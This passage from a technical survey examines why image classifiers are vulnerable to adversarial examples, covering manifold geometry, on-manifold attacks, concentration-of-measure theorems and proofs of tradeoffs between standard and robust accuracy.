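For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. (The earlier estimate of about 20 dimensions comes from a different method, based on distances between neighbours.) On ImageNet, the ratio for a standard ResNet-50 exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues found the same in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The set for a meaningless string of letters was as high-dimensional as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

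They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. The more robust networks had lower ratios, and static had to change more before these networks classified it confidently. But the most robust ones still had ratios of about 250. In one network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can be considerably robust even when its ratio is close to the maximum. In the most robust network shown, with 71.1% robust accuracy, a few samples looked like real animals, and these came from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140.

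Salvatore and colleagues argue that this high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. They make the argument precise by modelling the set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

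where R is a typical radius. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by an average squared amount of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. The other term covers images that lie beyond its edge in the remaining directions. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that filled all 3,072 dimensions.

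The trend is real, but the model's numbers do not explain actual attacks. The usual budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a squared length of up to about 3, which on average is too short to reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Under the model, the most robust networks also cannot become much more robust, because lowering d from 250 to 10 raises the first term only from 470 to 510. But networks with d = 250 still fail on more than a quarter of test images.

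A network's confident region has all 3,072 dimensions, whether the network is robust or fragile. If a network gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it also gives more than 90% to every image close enough to it, so the region has some thickness in every direction. An ellipsoid with fewer dimensions would have no thickness in the missing directions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, not how many dimensions the region has.

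### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

The way the samples are made ties the ratio to robustness. Pure static has the maximum ratio, 3,072. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the static, so its samples are still mostly static and their ratio stays near the maximum. A robust network needs large changes, which must add some pattern that it associates with the class, and samples that share a pattern have a lower ratio. Robustness could therefore lower the measured dimension, rather than a lower dimension making the network robust. Adversarial training could also cause both.

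Salvatore and colleagues argue that their result counts against the feature account, because robust networks compress the whole set of images they recognise rather than merely ignoring certain features. But a network that ignores fragile features needs larger changes before it becomes confident, which would lower the ratio too, so the correlation seems to fit both accounts.

A direct test would change the geometry and measure whether robustness improves. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its method trains a network one layer at a time, keeping the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under attack fell more slowly than a conventionally trained network's. However, these comparisons used only a single-step gradient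 attack and random noise, and weak attacks have often made fragile networks look robust. The method also shapes signals in the hidden layers, so the results don't show how reducing the dimension of the perceptual manifold itself would affect robustness.

### Can an off-manifold perturbation still carry features?

Whether a perturbation that leaves the manifold can be informative depends on whether natural images vary in its direction anywhere on the manifold. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, natural images never vary in that direction, so the perturbation is as uninformative as a change to a corner pixel that is mid-grey in every image. Its direction also comes from one network's random starting weights, so a network with different starting weights should be unaffected. Perturbations like this would be bugs in Nakkiran's sense.

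On a curved manifold, a direction can lead off the manifold at one image and along it at another. A small step to the right leaves a circle at its rightmost point but follows it at the top. Similarly, adding faint dog fur to a cat may produce an image unlike any natural one, although natural dogs differ from each other in that texture. The manifold of CIFAR-10 must curve a great deal, since each class has only about 20 dimensions by one estimate, while the whole dataset needs 216 directions to cover 95% of its variance. A perturbation perpendicular to the manifold at the original image, like those Stutz and colleagues measured, can therefore still contain a pattern that predicts the labels of other images.

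Shamir and colleagues come close to this position when they link off-manifold directions with non-robust features and call the two accounts complementary. The link does not always hold, because some off-manifold directions carry no information. But ordinary adversarial examples often transfer, and networks trained on them with wrong labels learn to recognise natural images. Both findings would be very surprising if attacks mainly exploited directions along which natural images never vary.

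The difference determines how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust. Better regularisation can shrink the weights on directions in which the data do not vary without reducing accuracy, but a direction with little variance may also separate the classes very well, as in the earlier Gaussian example. The relabelling results suggest that a good deal of vulnerability on CIFAR-10 would remain after such regularisation.

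## Do adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold?

Adversarial examples exist on the data manifold, at least for artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. These on-manifold examples are ordinary mistakes, inputs that the natural distribution could have produced and that the classifier gets wrong. Some researchers suspect that most adversarial examples come from such mistakes. When the data has many dimensions, a classifier that gets a tiny share of natural inputs wrong can have a misclassified input close to almost every natural input. This has been proved for some kinds of data, but photographs do not seem to meet the proof's conditions.

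### Errors close to every point on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The two spheres are the data manifold, so the true label of every point on it is known. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

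They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the true label cannot change. The attack started from random points on the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

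A simpler network helps explain how errors can be so rare and yet so close. After a suitable rotation of the input, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the result is positive. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. At a random point the squares are all fairly small, so the sum is close to the average α and the individual faults cancel. An attacker moves the point towards the coordinates whose α is too high, and the faults add up.

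With an unlimited supply of new points, the same network learned a perfect boundary, and the adversarial examples disappeared. A classifier can therefore avoid them on this dataset, but only if it makes almost no errors.

### The bound, and why it fails for digits

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

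Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10.

The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends down to 0.10 above the equator. Doubling the average distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower than 1%.

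Sixty networks of three different designs came close to this limit at many stages of training. A classifier on the spheres can therefore become much more robust only by making far fewer errors, so there is no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in this case.

MNIST digits vary mainly in a few directions, whereas a sphere varies equally in all of them, so errors on digits can be farther away. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of the digits by cutting across the direction in which digits vary most, and its average distance from a digit was 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate does not explain why they were so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

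### More general theorems and their assumptions

The sphere result is a case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all the probability lies close to any set that holds a fair share of it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applied this to images that come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random Gaussian numbers, called the latent code, into an image. They assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, changing the code by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance. If no class contains more than half the images, then for any classifier the share of images within distance η of another generated image with a different predicted label is at least

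1 − 1.25 · exp( −(η/L)² / 2 ).

For η = 2L this is 83%. Suppose that L = 1 and that images are about as long as their codes, whose typical length is √d. With 100 latent numbers, 83% of images then have a perturbation at most a fifth as long as the image that changes the prediction. With 10,000 latent numbers, the perturbation needs to be at most 2% as long as the image. If two classifiers agree on nearly all images, a similar theorem shows that small perturbations can change both predictions, which would be another reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

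The theorem covers any change in prediction, whether or not the true label also changes. It therefore applies even to a perfect classifier, whose prediction changes only when the true class does. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations cannot fool people, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent variables.

A theorem that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019 needs no generator. It treats an image as a point in a cube, with each of its n values between 0 and 1, and assumes that the density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of uniform static. If the classifier assigns less than half the cube to the class, the share of its images that are already misclassified or have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε is at least

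1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

With a moderate U, even a short perturbation makes this almost 1. But natural images are so unlike static that U may be enormous.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested this assumption in June 2026. For each class in three image collections, the researchers found the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all the class's images. They wrote its volume as exp(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, so a typical box filled about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube and U was at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. With that value, the theorem gives no guarantee for ε below about 28, and a perturbation of that length can turn any such image uniformly grey.

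At 96 × 96 pixels, λ rose to 2.91, so the assumption is further from true at higher resolution. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers had only a few hundred original images per class and made the rest by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them. But the gap between 10¹⁰⁶⁷ and a moderate U is too wide for this uncertainty to matter much. A class that fills so little of the cube could in principle have a robust classifier if it is also well separated from the other classes, but the study could not check that separation.

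Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions. The researchers trained 64 networks on each collection, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and compared the most robust network at each size. From the smallest images to the largest, the mean squared change per value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell about sixfold for food photographs and more than twentyfold for identifying which AI generator had made a picture. The total length of the perturbation still grew, because the largest images had 39 times as many values as the smallest.

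The study does not establish whether geometry, the data or network design is responsible. Tanay and Griffin showed with enlarged digits that extra dimensions alone do not have this effect on every classifier. Larger photographs also contain real detail that smaller ones lack, and some of that detail may add fragile features.

### Searching for errors along the manifold

The theorems show that errors must be close under certain conditions. One can also search for them on a manifold directly, provided that the search does not change the true label. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image x̃ that the classifier gets wrong, although the original label y is still the most probable one under the true distribution:

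p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

An image of a 5 that has become more likely to be a 6 therefore does not count, however small the change. To find examples that do count, they search among latent codes:

1. For each class separately, train an encoder that turns an image into ten numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers back into an image.
2. Encode the test image.
3. Use gradients to change the code, moving each number by at most 0.3, so that the classifier's loss on the decoded image rises.
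4. Decode the result.

Since the decoder was trained on only one class, Stutz and colleagues assume that whatever it produces belongs to that class. They didn't need a learned decoder for their artificial letters, because they had the program that draws them. The attack could then change only a letter's position, size, slant and rotation.

On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalisation, which fits the result for the spheres.

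Training on these examples should therefore improve standard accuracy, and it did. The gain was large for the artificial letters, especially with few training images. It was smaller for handwritten characters and disappeared for Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images the decoder reproduced less faithfully. Training without a decoder, on the worst rotation, shift, scale and shear for each image, restored the gain on both datasets and worked better than using random alterations of the same kinds.

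Ordinary attacks, by contrast, succeeded about as often even when more training data made an ordinarily trained network more accurate. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the success rate could have been too close to its maximum to show small improvements. But Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size on photographs of faces and reached the same conclusion.

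With adversarial training, more data improved both accuracy and robustness. On the artificial letters, an adversarially trained network needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of an ordinary one. Stutz and colleagues infer that a network can be both robust and accurate if it is trained on more data. That is good evidence for letters with an unambiguous label, but achieving both may be harder on photographs.

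### How far to trust a learned manifold

A learned decoder only approximates the manifold. When Stutz and colleagues used one to generate altered letters and faces, some of the letters had shapes that no real font would produce, and most of the faces did not look realistic. An attacker searches for codes that make the classifier fail, so the search may tend to find codes for which the decoder produces images off the manifold. Such images would be off-manifold adversarial examples, even though they are labelled on-manifold.

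Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce far more realistic pictures. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model towards pictures where the true class and a chosen wrong class meet. The resulting pictures resemble natural test errors, in which a classifier is thought to rely on misleading context. But the true label may be unclear near where two classes meet, and Stutz and colleagues' definition excludes an image whose label has changed.

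*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's latent code in the autoencoder of a pretrained diffusion model, which favours smooth, coherent perturbations that transfer well between networks. This is weaker evidence about the manifold, because the autoencoder is designed to compress and rebuild images, and an altered code may not decode to a natural image.

We have some reason to trust diffusion models more than older generators. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) studies generators that contain errors. In diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the errors mostly moved images along the manifold, changing an object's shape without spoiling the image. Models trained with flow matching, a related method, were less reliable. However, these results cover typical errors, not the worst-case errors an attacker would look for.

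### A manifold with a known boundary

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a program instead of a learned generator to draw their images. Each image is 60 × 60 pixels and shows a single curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. The program draws the curve from a latent code and computes its true label, so they could recompute the label after every attack and estimate how far any curve was from the true boundary between the classes.

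This improves on the earlier work in two ways. People can look at the curves and judge whether a change is visible, which is impossible for a point on a 500-dimensional sphere. The classes also share a boundary. Kindermans and Staats object that Gilmer et al. and Stutz et al. treated classes as separate manifolds, although a handwritten 1 and 7 can be indistinguishable. Without a shared boundary, one cannot measure whether a misclassified example was a hard case.

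They trained a network on about 66 million curves, 55 times the number of images in ImageNet:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified curves | 98.75% |
| Most damaging attack on the latent code | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, ℓ2 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack, after training with random noise | 92.84% |

On-manifold attacks did little damage at any size Kindermans and Staats tried. Larger changes to the code more often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The remaining errors tended to be hard cases. About 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes lay very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. The share for on-manifold adversarial examples was in between, and people often found those examples ambiguous too. Pixel attacks, by contrast, succeeded on both easy and hard curves.

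The noise used in training had a typical length of 4.8, far longer than the attack perturbations. Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. The network then resisted most pixel attacks, and its remaining errors were again mostly hard cases. Their result suggests that blatant mistakes occur when images leave the manifold, and that plenty of accurately labelled data can remove these mistakes.

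They doubt that the remedy would work as well on photographs. When they trained on only about 33,000 curves, accuracy on unmodified curves was 89.35%. ImageNet has far fewer images than their full dataset, and its labels are less certain. Noise training was also less effective when they doubled the width and height of the pictures, with accuracy under attack falling to 88.52% for the same change per pixel.

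### Adversarial examples as errors in noise

A related view is that adversarial examples are the same kind of mistake that networks make on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared the two directly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. The nearest error is then exactly −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) away from the original image.

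With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the errors found with random noise. Ford and colleagues measured both the error rate and the distance to the nearest error for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most images lay near the line that the formula predicts.

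When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to copies of one picture of a panda, 0.1% of the copies were labelled "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest image with this label is at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at distance 0.024. The formula would predict that distance only if 38% of the noisy copies were labelled "indri". Networks are therefore close to linear in many directions around an image, though perhaps not in the directions most useful to an attacker.

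For any classifier that misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the noisy copies meet the concentration condition that natural images fail. But noisy copies lie off the manifold of clear photographs, so the theorem does not show that adversarial examples are errors within the natural distribution.

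Training results mostly support the connection between robustness to attacks and accuracy on noisy images. Adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, and training on noise made them somewhat more robust to attacks. Several defences that stronger attacks had already broken also failed to improve accuracy in noise. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations but was no more accurate in noise. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, so robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to other changes in an image.

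Some researchers have used such results to argue that non-robust features are a special case of a wider problem, in which networks learn superficial patterns that hold in the training data and fail when those patterns change for any reason. For example, a network can correctly classify half of the images in ImageNet when they are reduced to fine detail that looks uniformly grey to people. On this view, research should focus less on small worst-case perturbations and more on tests with many kinds of altered images.

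Engstrom and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand a wider range of changes. They replied that sensitivity to noise, which most researchers had regarded as a fault that better models would lose, could also come from useful features that people do not notice. The two accounts are compatible because Ford and colleagues explain why a network that fails in noise has an adversarial example nearby, but not why it fails on noise that people can easily ignore.

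### Which attacks each claim covers

Fawzi and colleagues measured attacks on and off an approximate CIFAR-10 manifold, using a generator with 100 latent numbers. The table gives the perturbation length, as a share of the typical image length, that is enough to change the prediction for the most vulnerable quarter of images:

| Network | Test error | Attack kept on the manifold | Unrestricted attack |
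|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary training | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Their theorem allows perturbations with lengths of up to 10%, so it does not explain why these networks are so fragile. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, staying on the manifold makes the perturbation about 30 times longer. Ordinary attacks with a small budget therefore succeed mostly by leaving the manifold. Stutz and colleagues' measurements also suggest this, since the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The claim that adversarial examples are natural errors applies to the longer attacks that are restricted to the manifold. Those attacks often change the image visibly, as when Shamir and colleagues turned a plane into a bird.

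Adversarial training narrows the difference, since it made the unrestricted perturbation ten times longer but the on-manifold one only 1.4 times longer. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) likewise finds that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones. An adversarially trained network may therefore still have many on-manifold errors, and Stutz and colleagues' results suggest that better generalisation would reduce them.

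In principle, a classifier could resist off-manifold attacks without losing accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues replace each incoming image with the nearest one on the manifold before classifying it. If the classifier's predictions are stable within a distance r along the manifold, it then resists any perturbation shorter than r/2, and its accuracy on natural images is unchanged. The reasoning is the same as in Tramèr's proof about detectors.

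The construction needs the exact manifold, and attackers have broken defences that relied on learned manifolds. The construction also helps little where r is small. In the earlier example, the blurred cats and dogs are both natural images and differ in a single corner pixel, so replacing an attacked image with the nearest natural one cannot recover the right label.

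## When does mathematics force accuracy to fall as robustness rises?

A tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy is unavoidable when no single classifier reaches the highest level of both that the data allow. Blurred images of cats and dogs that differ only in a corner pixel are one example. An attack can also make a task harder without changing which classifier does best. In that case the highest robust accuracy is lower than the highest standard accuracy, but the same classifier reaches both, so there is no tradeoff. For several simple kinds of data, researchers have proved whether a tradeoff is unavoidable, even with unlimited training data and no restriction on the classifier.

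### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known proof is by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature equals η · y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

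Let p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The weak features behave like the 900 faint pixels in Goh's example, so the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can subtract 0.2 · y from every weak feature, and their average then predicts the correct label only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of more than 1.

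Tsipras and colleagues prove that no combination of the features can be both accurate and robust. The attack gives the weak features of each class exactly the distribution that the other class's weak features had before the attack. The strong feature and the weak ones therefore either indicate the same class or conflict. Let A be the probability that the classifier outputs the indicated class when they agree, and W the probability that it outputs the class that the weak features indicate when they conflict, each averaged over the two classes.

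1. Without an attack, the weak features come from the right class, and the strong feature agrees with them with probability p. The standard error is p(1 − A) + (1 − p)(1 − W).
2. Under the attack, the weak features indicate the wrong class, so they conflict with the strong feature whenever it is right. The accuracy is p(1 − W) + (1 − p)(1 − A), and robust accuracy can't be higher than this.
3. Multiply the standard error by p/(1 − p). The W term becomes p(1 − W), as in step 2, and the A term becomes at least as large as the one in step 2, because p is at least one half.

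So if the standard error is at most δ, robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the factor is 19:

| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature matches the first row exactly. Another classifier chooses at random, using the strong feature a fifth of the time and the average of the weak features otherwise. If the attacker can't predict the choice, this classifier has 98.9% standard accuracy and 19.1% robust accuracy, which is close to the limit.

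The theorem requires the strong feature to be imperfect. With p = 1, that feature gives 100% on both measures, and the tradeoff disappears. The theorem also requires a budget of at least 2η, which is enough to give the weak features the other class's distribution. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the weak average would still have 93.3% robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training of a linear classifier on such data gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when p is at most 0.975 and the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.133 when d = 900). Adversarial training puts no weight on the weak features, and both accuracies equal p.

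### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity that holds for every classifier:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. In the example above, the weak average has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%, while the strong feature has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 0%.

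Lowering the boundary error need not raise the natural error, so the identity does not imply a tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it must. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε. The true label is −1 in the first stripe, +1 in the second, and continues to alternate. An attacker who can move an input by up to ε can always reach the next stripe.

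| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Their training method, TRADES, puts an adjustable weight on the second part of the error. For a classifier that answers with the sign of a score f(x), it minimises

E[ φ( f(x) · y ) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) ],

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term is small when the score has the same sign as the label. The second is small when the scores for the natural and altered inputs have the same sign, so it pushes the boundary away from the data. It doesn't use the label at all, unlike the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which compares the answer for the altered image with the label. In the stripes example, the solution approaches the accurate classifier as λ grows and the constant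 one as λ shrinks to zero.

With more than two classes, TRADES uses the KL divergence to measure how much the network's output probabilities change. *THAT* (2021) points out that with many classes, those with almost no probability dominate this term. Some of the accuracy lost in practice could therefore come from the choice of loss function rather than from the data.

### Gaussian classes of unequal size

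For two Gaussian classes, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the most robust classifier exactly. The classes have means +μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a share π of the inputs belongs to the first class. For an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length of μ, the most robust classifier answers with the sign of

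(1 − ε/‖μ‖) · xᵀμ − q/2, where q = ln( (1 − π)/π ).

With ε = 0 this is the most accurate classifier. The proof first shows that no curved boundary can beat a flat one, because of all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, the half-space on one side of a flat boundary gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. With a flat boundary, the worst attack moves each class a distance ε towards the other. The task then becomes ordinary classification with the means closer together, which has a well-known solution.

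If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the factor in front of xᵀμ doesn't affect the sign. The most accurate classifier is then also the most robust. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it has 84.1% standard accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy. No classifier does better on either measure, so the 15-point gap isn't caused by a tradeoff between them.

Unequal classes change this. Suppose the first class makes up only 20% of the inputs. The classifier should then answer "first class" only when xᵀμ exceeds some threshold above zero, because the class is rare. Under attack the evidence is weaker, so rarity counts for more and the best threshold moves further out:

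| Classifier | Threshold | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Always answers "second class" | – | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy falls on the rare class. Without an attack, the most accurate classifier recognises 62% of its members and the most robust one only 35%. Dobriban and colleagues give an even more extreme case with three classes in a row, holding 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs, where a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the most accurate one. They also show that, with three classes, a small change in the problem can make the most robust classifier change abruptly.

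All this assumes that the data vary equally in every direction. When they do not, there can be a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness even if the classes are equally common, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) extends the question from classification to models that predict a number.

### Has the attacker changed the true label?

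In the stripes example, the accurate classifier has a robust error of 100% even though it never gives a wrong answer. When the attacker moves an input from a −1 stripe to a +1 stripe, the classifier correctly answers +1, but this counts as a robust error because the original label was −1.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that apparently contradictory results in this field can come from different definitions, and distinguishes three kinds of robust error. A fourth, which counts only perturbations that leave the true label unchanged, appears in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023). Applied to the stripes with the worst perturbation of size ε, they rank the classifiers differently:

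| An error occurs when the answer for the altered input differs from… | Always right | Always answers +1 |
|---|---|---|
| the true label of the original input | 100% | 50% |
| the classifier's own answer for the original | 100% | 0% |
| the true label of the altered input | 0% | 100% |
| the original label, counting only perturbations that preserve it | 0% | 50% |

The first row gives the usual definition. It suits photographs if the budget is too small to change what a picture shows, but that assumption fails for the stripes.

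The objection also applies beyond this artificial case. Tsipras and colleagues' attack gives the weak features the distribution they have in the other class. Even when the strong feature still indicates the original class, natural inputs with the same values as a typical attacked input belong to the other class by about 3.5 million to one. In the Gaussian examples too, the most accurate classifier gives the most probable label for every input, so an attack can change its answer only by changing which label is most probable.

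Whether that makes the tradeoff an artefact depends on how the true label is defined. If it is the most probable class given the pixels, the attacker has created an actual member of the other class, and the classifier labels it correctly. If it records which animal was photographed, altering the file afterwards cannot change it, and the classifier is wrong. People who rely on the classifier for security usually care about the second definition. Under that definition the tradeoff is real, but it comes from a loss of information that no classifier could recover.

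Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, bound the cost by how much of the data lies near the true boundary. Let s be the share of natural inputs within ε of the boundary of the most accurate classifier. Then:

standard error of the most robust classifier
≤ its robust error
≤ robust error of the most accurate classifier
≤ lowest possible standard error + s.

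The middle step holds because no classifier has a lower robust error than the most robust one, and the last holds because robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Robustness therefore never requires giving up more than s in accuracy. In the Gaussian example with unequal classes, s is about 15.5% and the actual loss is 2.5 points, so the bound can be loose.

Chowdhury and Urner also show that a budget only slightly too large can make a most accurate and a most robust classifier disagree on half of all inputs, even if labels are certain and a gap separates the classes. This disagreement need not mean a tradeoff, because several classifiers can be equally robust. Suppose that every input has a certain label and that natural inputs of different classes are always more than ε apart. Take any most robust classifier and correct its answer at each natural input that it gets wrong.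 The corrections don't make it less robust elsewhere, because an attacker can't reach a corrected point from a natural input of another class. The resulting classifier is perfectly accurate and as robust as before. So when labels are certain, a tradeoff is unavoidable only if the attacker can turn some natural inputs into natural inputs of another class.

As a remedy, Chowdhury and Urner propose varying the budget between inputs. Each training input gets a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest training input with a different label, so the regions for different classes never overlap. They prove that, as long as labels are certain, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches perfect accuracy when trained on points from these regions. But where classes are close together, a real attacker can make changes larger than the radius.

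### Changing the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, locate a different fault. They assume that the most probable label stays the same within the budget, which is the usual assumption for images. What does change is how probable it is. Writing p for the true probabilities of the labels and p_θ for the network's, the usual robust error and their replacement, SCORE, are

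usual: E[ max over x′ of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x′) ) ],
SCORE: E[ max over x′ of KL( p(y | x′) ‖ p_θ(y | x′) ) ].

SCORE differs from the usual error only in using the true probabilities at x′ instead of x. Suppose two equally common pictures lie within the budget of each other, and the true probability of "cat" is 90% for one and 70% for the other. The usual error requires the network to give 90% for both pictures and also 70% for both. A network that gives the exact probabilities has an error of 0.135, while one that gives 80% for both has an error of 0.032. Training therefore favours the less accurate probabilities, although both networks answer "cat" for both pictures. Under SCORE, the exact probabilities have an error of zero.

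Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE can't be computed directly. If some distance measure replaces the KL divergence, however, the triangle inequality gives

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where R is the usual robust error and C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering R helps at first, but once it falls below C, any further reduction forces the lower limit on SCORE upwards. In a one-dimensional test C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when R reached roughly that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why adversarially trained networks often get worse if training goes on too long.

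In practice they replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the standard accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. For a larger network that also trained on a million generated images, standard accuracy rose from 85.97% to 88.10% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73% to 61.51%. These gains support the theory less than they suggest, because the plain distance measures that the inequality covers most directly had lower standard accuracy than the KL divergence, and squared error may help for other reasons, such as penalising badly misclassified images less severely.

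Pang and colleagues also found that a tradeoff remained when they varied the weight on the robustness term. Reducing the weight from 6 to 2 raised standard accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% but lowered robust accuracy from 60.78% to 60.13%. They attribute the remaining tradeoff to limited training data, since their reconciliation of accuracy and robustness holds only on average over the whole distribution.

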